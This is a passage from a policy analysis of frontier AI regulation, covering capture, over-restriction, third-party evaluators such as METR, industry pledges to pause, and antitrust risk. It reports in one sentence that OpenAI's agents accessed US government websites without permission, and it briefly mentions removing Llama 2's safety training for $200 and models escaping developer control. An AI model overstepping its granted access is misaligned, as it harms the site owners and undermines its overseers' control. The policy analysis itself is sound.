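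Thierer's argument was about licensing, though, where it is much stronger. A developer that can't release a model without permission loses time as well as money, and the drug and bank cases suggest that waiting hurts small firms most. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires such permission. Opponents can reasonably fear that a registration system will become a licensing system after the first serious accident, much as thalidomide helped Kefauver's bill through Congress. That prediction is about later laws, so it can't be tested on the present ones.

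Open models raise a separate problem because their developers can't keep promises about copies that other people run. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly acting with them. It could stop a planned release but would do little about weights that other people had already downloaded. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. All this puts more pressure on the decision to release, and a cautious company may withhold its weights. Whether that is over-restriction depends on how dangerous the model is.

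Companies that fine-tune open models need to know whether the original developer's training compute counts as theirs. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. SB 53 counts the compute the person "has used", which seems to exclude the original developer's share. The FRONTIER Act's wording is vaguer. Clarifying this in the statute would save many small companies legal fees.

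### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

No study has yet measured whether rules for frontier models keep companies out of the market. The closest evidence is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of nearly every size.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps that leave a store have hardly any users, so the exits alone are weak evidence of harm. The fall in new apps matters more, because some of the missing apps would have succeeded and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run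 users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Google was also rejecting and suspending many more apps in 2018 for its own reasons, so it is harder to tell how much of the change the law caused.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring visits. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

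These results support the general claim that fixed compliance costs favour large companies, but they don't transfer easily to frontier models. The measured harm largely involved tiny firms, which the AI thresholds exclude. The GDPR applied even to an app made by two people, who couldn't train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

The website study suggests one way exempt companies could still lose business. Websites chose the big suppliers partly because they trusted those suppliers to comply. A bank buying AI software might likewise insist on a published risk framework and an outside audit, and a start-up would then have to pay for both even if every legal threshold exempted it as intended.

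### The case that industry weakens the rules

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. But OpenAI had been lobbying in Brussels against treating its general-purpose models as high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine published a month later. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would be very unlikely to lobby against them.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and fewer worried about rules that keep out newcomers. Companies' influence on the policy agenda came up in 15 interviews, their direct advocacy in 13, and their influence over academic research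 in 10. One European expert said companies had tried to narrow the AI Act by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open-source models.

The study provides better evidence of which channels of influence exist than of how strong they are. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience and showed them a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably made some answers more common. They didn't interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not agree on which outcomes would count as capture. Most of them didn't think American AI policy was already captured.

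Later work has expanded the list of channels more than it has strengthened the evidence. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) used 27 mechanisms of influence and 100 news articles. Articles can show that a mechanism exists, but counting them can't show how common it is, because journalists can only write about the lobbying they see. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that capture threatens AI safety rules in particular, but his case rests mostly on the general theory of capture rather than new measurements.

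The most systematic data come from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments to US agencies on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments cited fewer than half as many sources as university or civil-society comments of the same length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. These results are evidence against the idea that companies use superior knowledge to overwhelm regulators, since comments written for that purpose should be full of technical evidence.

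This is some evidence against information capture through public comments, but it isn't a direct test, because Wagner worried about the total volume of material and the study compares comments of equal length. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. A company can also describe its own unpublished data without citing anything. Tran and colleagues note that trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, so some firms may leave the careful argument to their associations. The study didn't examine private meetings or whether the comments changed any rule.

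The industry is also divided. In 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose what they consider excessive regulation of AI. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. Laffont and Tirole's warning that opposing lobbies don't reliably cancel out applies here, and both sides include frontier developers.

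### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first.

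Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out the main objections to the draft. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, who could certify themselves instead of needing a licence. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The draft would also override about the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

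Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This slightly overstates the imbalance, because the department would already have to prove the danger to win. But a judge who had to list only the harms of blocking might well give them extra weight.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill, and that the risk thresholds came from California law. He thought the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. He promised to revise the part about state law so that states could still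 set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that some mistakes with frontier models can't be undone, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He agreed that the June shutdown had been a terrible way to do it.

The FRONTIER Act could wrongly shut down a model for several weeks, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model online while the case was argued. A court can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if officials already have good evidence.

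The draft clearly served Anthropic's interests, since the company had just lost two models to an order it couldn't appeal. Its officers could also have sincerely believed that the same protection was good for the public. To find capture, Carpenter and Moss would require a policy that had moved away from the public interest, and no committee had adopted the draft. Anthropic's own earlier standard is stronger evidence against it. In June, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, the company had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. A law with self-certified evaluators and no power to update its standards is hard to call rigorous.

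## Outside evaluators and the companies' pledges to slow development

In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). No federal law yet requires frontier developers to let outsiders inspect their models, but some have allowed it anyway, and some have promised to slow development. These private arrangements, like public regulation, can result in capture or over-restriction. An outside evaluator, which tests a developer's models or audits its practices, can come to serve that developer, and a pause can keep models from people who would have benefited from them.

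### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its own models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

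The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Companies find their own auditors and face no legal consequences if they don't. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Critics they interviewed doubted that self-policing would be enough, and one argued that only legal liability and regulation could reduce the risks.

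The board committee probably adds least, because directors answer to shareholders and may worry less about a risk that falls mostly on other people. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could learn a lot from each other that way, but newcomers would have no say in standards that might later become law.

### METR inside Anthropic

Before it signed the accord, Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace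 and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them.

METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted mortgage ratings, in which sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. But Anthropic still chose METR and decides what METR's staff may see.

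Anthropic can also require redactions, which it had described as narrow. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

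That is a respectable reason, since publishing the information might speed up a race that many people want to slow. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. However, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is the kind of evidence outside scientists would most want to see, and they have to rely on METR's judgment instead.

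Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other people can evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. The November report falls well short of that standard, though mostly because of Anthropic. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because those claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

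SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions, although nobody has shown that they changed a finding. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. When an examiner finds a problem, a government agency can order the bank to fix it, while METR can only publish what it found, less the redactions.

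Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership to sell Claude to businesses since December 2025. That gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

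### OpenAI's assessors and California's certificates

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay can be as useful to a developer as redaction, because a critical report may come out when the model is nearly out of date.

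Because METR is in both companies, one team can compare how two competitors handle the same problem, which neither could easily find out about the other. But if METR overlooks a problem at one company, it may well overlook the same problem at the other.

On 9 September, according to Lau and colleagues, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and a companion law that registers AI auditors. Certification can keep out evaluators that are incompetent or too close to the industry, but it doesn't by itself determine which certified evaluator examines a given developer, who pays, or what the evaluator gets to see. A 2025 version of SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, which would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them.

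| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Left to the company | The company | Left to the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic, though METR can say that it did |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Donors, for METR; unclear for the others | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, which can also ask for delay |
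| California's SB 813 | The state decides who is eligible | Not settled by a certificate | Not settled by a certificate | Not settled by a certificate |

### Private regulators with a government licence

A more ambitious plan would have private evaluators do much of a regulator's job. Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop this plan, which they first proposed in 2019, in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, a company the system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to industry takes choices about values away from voters.

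In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome, and keeps auditing them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete, so each has reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. The scheme would help against over-restriction because a company could switch from a slow or heavy-handed regulator to another.

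Companies that can switch evaluators can also reward leniency. Suppose two evaluators each charge $2 million, and the stricter one is likely to delay a release by a month, which would cost the developer $100 million. The stricter evaluator couldn't win the contract even if it worked for free. Hadfield and Clark expect government audits to prevent this, since a private regulator has to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

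That should work where failures are common enough to count. If driverless cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the difference will show up within a year. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient evaluator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a strict one has five clients, each with a 0.1% chance. Over five years, the lenient evaluator still has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of a clean record, compared with 98% for the strict one. The two would probably look equally good when their licences came up for renewal.

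Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, worries that private testing firms would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Manufacturers pay for that testing too, so testing can work even when the tested company pays for it. But Underwriters Laboratories began in the 1890s with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty products caused fires. AI evaluators don't yet have comparable backers, partly because, as Lorica says, nobody knows how to price the risks.

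### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors can be made honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their smoke and waste water and reported to the regulator each year.

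The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

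The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not just from hiring more honest people.

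The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old system. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

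The experiment introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available about AI evaluators, yet the AI schemes have copied little of its design. None assigns evaluators at random. METR's donations serve some of the purpose of the common pool, since no developer can reduce METR's income by dropping it, but the donors could lose interest. Nobody routinely repeats a sample of an evaluator's tests. OpenAI's four assessors could check one another if they examined the same questions, but each has its own scope. The federal FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory but let developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

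Repeating a measurement is also easier with a chimney. A second engineer can measure the same smoke, and the law sets a limit on it. For AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. As in Gujarat, a second team could still repeat some parts of an assessment, such as a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not a judgment about whether a company's culture is safe. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly says that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

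A false alarm about a model would be like reporting a clean chimney as dirty. The Gujarat experiment provides less evidence about that error, because the old auditors nearly always erred in the factory's favour. But paying for accuracy penalises mistakes in both directions, whereas an evaluator that mainly fears missing a disaster would have the same reason as a drug regulator to be too strict.

### The pledges to slow down

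Amodei's September essay also called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar.

OpenAI then had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had got into US government websites without permission, and on 25 September it paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it said it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited less than two months for a better model.

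Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

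Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay itself adds little safety and deprives the public of little. Its main value would be whatever Anthropic fixes in the meantime.

### When a pause restrains competition

Companies that compete by improving their products can all benefit if they agree to improve them more slowly. Suppose a developer that pauses alone for six weeks loses $300 million of business to its rivals. If the rivals pause too, it keeps that business and saves $100 million on computing. The joint pause would then be profitable even if it made nobody safer, and customers would pay the same subscription for older models.

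A developer that sincerely fears its technology would also want its rivals to pause, because otherwise its customers may move to someone less careful. Wanting a joint pause is therefore no evidence of motive either way. Pausing alone and losing business is much better evidence that a developer is worried.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls as cover for delaying them. The companies settled without admitting it. Delaying pollution controls makes the public less safe, whereas an AI pause might make it safer, but American antitrust law gives companies little room to argue that. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept public safety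 as a defence for an agreement not to compete.

Trump's signature on the accord doesn't solve this problem, because officials can't exempt companies from antitrust law without authority from Congress. The accord itself carries fairly little antitrust risk, since it covers controls and audits, not slowing development. Regular meetings about standards would become riskier if the companies also discussed when to train or release their models.

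Embedded evaluators complicate matters further because safety pacts and cartels both need a way to verify that members are keeping their word. Secret agreements between competitors often collapse because members cheat. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Evaluators who confirm that a company has secured its training systems help the public whatever its rivals do. A court would have more reason to be suspicious if they only confirmed that no company was moving faster than the others.

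Other evidence could help distinguish a pause for safety from one meant to limit competition. Internal messages might show whether a company decided to pause before or after it knew its rivals would. A pause for safety should end when the company passes a test it set beforehand, while a pause to limit competition would end when a rival resumed work. A safety pause should also cover only dangerous work. If the companies had also delayed price cuts or ordinary features, safety couldn't explain those delays. By these criteria, OpenAI's September pause looks like a safety measure, since it followed the company's own incidents. Anthropic's November delay is tied to a date instead of a test, which is weaker evidence of a safety motive, but Anthropic announced it without making it depend on anyone else.

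### The subscribers' lawsuit

By 19 September, a week after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that makes Grok) and Google. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies may lawfully copy each other's public decisions, as airlines do with fares, if each decides for itself. The subscribers' best evidence is that, within hours of an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down, Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment. The case against Google and SpaceXAI looks weaker because their leaders praised the essay without committing to anything. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is harder because OpenAI released a better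 model in November.

The case was still at an early stage in early December, with no reported ruling on whether the pledges were unlawful or whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. The plaintiffs say OpenAI unlawfully agreed to slow development, but Lau and colleagues also describe an effort by Florida to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

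## Safeguards against both failures

Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat did, is one of the few safeguards that researchers have tested in an experiment. The evidence for most other safeguards is weaker, and several reduce one failure but make the other worse.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think American agencies already resist capture better than most people assume, thanks to ordinary defences such as court review and public comment. They count the public cost of capture separately from the cost of the regulation. Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of harm, costs $60 million to follow, and loses $25 million of its value to capture. The public still gains $15 million. A safeguard that costs $10 million and cuts the loss from capture to $10 million would raise that gain to $20 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the gain would be only $10 million,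 less than without it.

### Limits on moving into the industry

Cooling-off rules temporarily restrict what officials may do after they leave government, so that a future job is less of an incentive while they are still regulating. One federal rule bars senior staff from contacting their old agency about its business for a year after they leave. The rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

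Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao report in ProMarket that they used this cutoff and the records of 22 million federal employees to identify those preserving their future job options. In 33 agencies, salaries bunch just below the cutoff. They estimate that about half the staff in those agencies respond to the rule, accepting a pay cut of $6,400 to stay under it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was exempt until 2013, and the bunching there began in 2014. Once the rule covered them, SEC lawyers above the cutoff brought more enforcement cases.

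The change at the SEC is better evidence of how a future job affects a regulator's decisions than Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators, because it affected some lawyers and not their colleagues, while the study compared whole states. That study had suggested the opposite, since more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with bunching write fewer rules and demand less paperwork. This is weaker evidence of capture, because the agencies differ in other ways and some of the paperwork they didn't demand may have been useless.

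Longer bans seem to achieve little. In one model, extending the ban to two years reduces leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Doubling the chance that a lenient official is caught and reprimanded reduces leniency by 50% and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. For each recruit lost, better detection therefore reduces leniency about three times as much as a longer ban.

State revolving-door laws had similarly modest effects. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied electricity prices from 1960 to 1996, as states adopted these laws at different times. Industrial prices grew more slowly for about three years and then returned to their old path, while household prices didn't respond. Commissions have to let utilities recover their costs eventually, which may be why the effect faded. The laws reduced the number of commissioners who went on to private jobs,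 but commissioners also served shorter terms. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners under these laws also had less expertise.

An agency with less expertise will probably over-restrict more, since an official who can't tell a serious risk from a trivial one may restrict both. It could also depend more on what companies say. Revolving-door rules can also protect incumbent politicians. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) found that when states applied these rules to legislators, fewer new candidates ran and more sitting members kept their seats.

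A ban also needs someone to enforce it. President Trump's first-term ethics order barred his appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door* found little evidence that the administration was enforcing it.

### Consumer advocates, open records and pay

Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up public offices to argue for consumers before the commissions that regulate utilities. The advocates see the utility's filings, hire their own experts and can appeal to the courts. The offices are cheap to run. In 2009, a typical one had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013, *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*).

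An advocate can change the outcome because a commission must base its decision on the evidence in front of it. In 2006 the Illinois utility ComEd asked for an 11% return on its shareholders' investment. The advocate's expert used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below what its own staff had recommended.

Across 1,349 price reviews from 1980 to 2007, commissions in states with consumer advocates allowed utilities returns about 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in other states did. This reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million a year. Fremeth and colleagues tried to account for states with fast-rising fuel costs being more likely to create advocates, so the effect is probably real, but it is mostly a transfer from shareholders to customers. The public gains overall only if the old returns were higher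 than utilities needed to keep investing. If an advocate pushes returns too low, the utility builds fewer power lines and data centres wait longer for power.

The advocates also shifted costs from households to business customers, probably because governors and attorneys general appoint most advocates, and households vote. An advocate at an AI regulator could similarly press for strictness on behalf of frightened voters and neglect the people who would have used a blocked product. The advocate's mandate would have to name both groups.

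Disclosing companies' private contacts with an agency would help an advocate know which arguments to answer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally requires people who lobby it privately about a pending rule to file a summary within two business days. With a similar rule, outsiders would have known about the FDA's many contacts with Biogen while the drug was still under review. There is little evidence on how often disclosure changes decisions, but it documents the link between industry action and policy that charges of capture usually lack. Disclosure could also discourage a company from reporting a dangerous flaw, so an agency could record the contact but keep the technical details secret until the flaw is fixed.

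Independent funding protects an agency from politicians who might cut its budget to help a donor, but not from the industry it regulates. The Federal Reserve funds itself, yet Beim found its New York examiners afraid to challenge banks. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies where salaries bunch just below the level that triggers post-employment restrictions tend to have more autonomy. Officials at these agencies have more power, so a former colleague who knows them is worth more to an employer.

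Paying regulators more makes it easier to hire and keep people who understand the technology, which should reduce both failures. But the government can't match what frontier developers pay, and well-paid officials may become more careful to avoid blame. There is better evidence for funding enough staff, since user fees and deadlines together made drug reviews much faster.

### Expiry dates, appeals and exemptions

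A restriction with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. This helps remove rules that have outlived their purpose, such as a compute threshold that now covers ordinary companies. But it also gives the industry a regular chance to bargain, as the drug user-fee law does, and a useful rule may lapse because Congress is deadlocked.

In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general "sunset" law, which put expiry dates on whole agencies. More than thirty states followed within about five years, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews required by these laws took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. It seems better to put expiry dates on particular restrictions than on the regulator.

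Requiring written reasons for a refusal lets the applicant correct a mistake or go to court. A slow appeal is of little use to a small company, and Hush-A-Phone's took almost eight years. Appeals can also bias decisions towards approval. A refused company will often sue, but people harmed by an approval may not find out for years, so an official who wants to avoid being overturned has a reason to approve. Letting a public advocate appeal approvals would partly offset this bias.

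Appeals don't help when an agency never makes a decision. Moss and Carpenter mention a proposal by Livermore and Revesz that the White House office that reviews new regulations should also review agencies' inaction. Such reviews could have caught the FCC's four years of silence. In AI, though, they would give more power to a White House that has already intervened for and against particular companies.

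Exempting small users is the simplest way to protect them from fixed compliance costs, but some small-scale uses are dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. Exemptions can be generous in most fields and narrow in the few where a small model could do great harm.

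### Waivers and the SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on real customers while the government suspends some of the rules. It reduces over-restriction when a rule written for an older technology unintentionally blocks a newer one, and it gives the regulator evidence about whether the rule was needed.

U.S. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version in the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would have 14 days to pass the application to the agencies whose rules the company wanted waived. Each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If it refused, it would have to explain the risk, say how likely it was and show why a narrower waiver wouldn't work. An agency that didn't respond in time would be presumed to have no objection. A company could expect an answer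 within about four and a half months.

The bill includes some sensible protections. Waivers would initially last two years. Companies would have to warn customers and report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and they could still be sued for damages. The scheme would end after 12 years.

Other parts of the bill make capture more likely. The director could overturn an agency's refusal of a waiver on appeal, even if the director had personally applied for the waiver and written the appeal. Waivers would be renewed almost automatically for up to ten years in total, unless circumstances had changed or the company had broken its agreement. Agencies must weigh the risk of "economic damage", but the bill defines this as physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A financial adviser that lost people's savings would therefore count only as an unfair practice, if at all.

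A waiver is a valuable favour to a named company, and the president can dismiss the official who grants it. A well-connected company could get years of experience with customers while its rivals were still obeying the rule. The bill avoids this problem for waivers that the director requests, because any company could then apply to use them. Opening every waiver to applications from any company would make lobbying for one less profitable. An independent panel could also hear the appeals.

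The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's sandbox for all industries and financial sandboxes in more than fifty countries. These examples show that governments like sandboxes, but not that sandboxes work. The chip designer Arm supports the SANDBOX Act for bringing "clarity and predictability", according to the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from September 2026, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The bill's scope supports that criticism, since a company could ask to waive almost any federal agency's rules as long as its product used AI.

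### Alternatives to a single gatekeeper

Open access means that the owner of shared infrastructure must serve competitors on published terms and justify any refusal, as AT&T had to after Carterfone. Under such a rule, a cloud company would offer outside developers the same access to chips as its own AI team. This reduces both failures, because the company can't use an untested safety claim to keep a rival out. But a duty to serve conflicts with screening, because a company that needs more evidence before it turns customers away will accept more who are dangerous. It would also have less reason to build data centres if rivals could use them on equal terms.

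Public compute gives researchers access to chips that does not depend on AI developers, so they can check a developer's safety claims without asking its permission. Some of these researchers may later work for the regulator. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a shared national AI research resource in January 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute.

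The amounts are small by industry standards. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100 in 2024, $50 million would rent about 1,000 of the chips for a year. That would support a good deal of testing, but $50 million was only half their estimated cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A public programme also creates a new gatekeeper. The committee that allocates the chips may favour famous universities, and companies that donate computing time could discourage research that embarrasses them.

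Having more than one body review each application can reduce either failure or both, depending on how their decisions are combined. Suppose each reviewer gets one application in ten wrong, independently of the others.

| Rule | Good applications wrongly refused | Bad applications wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can approve | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two must approve | 19% | 1% |
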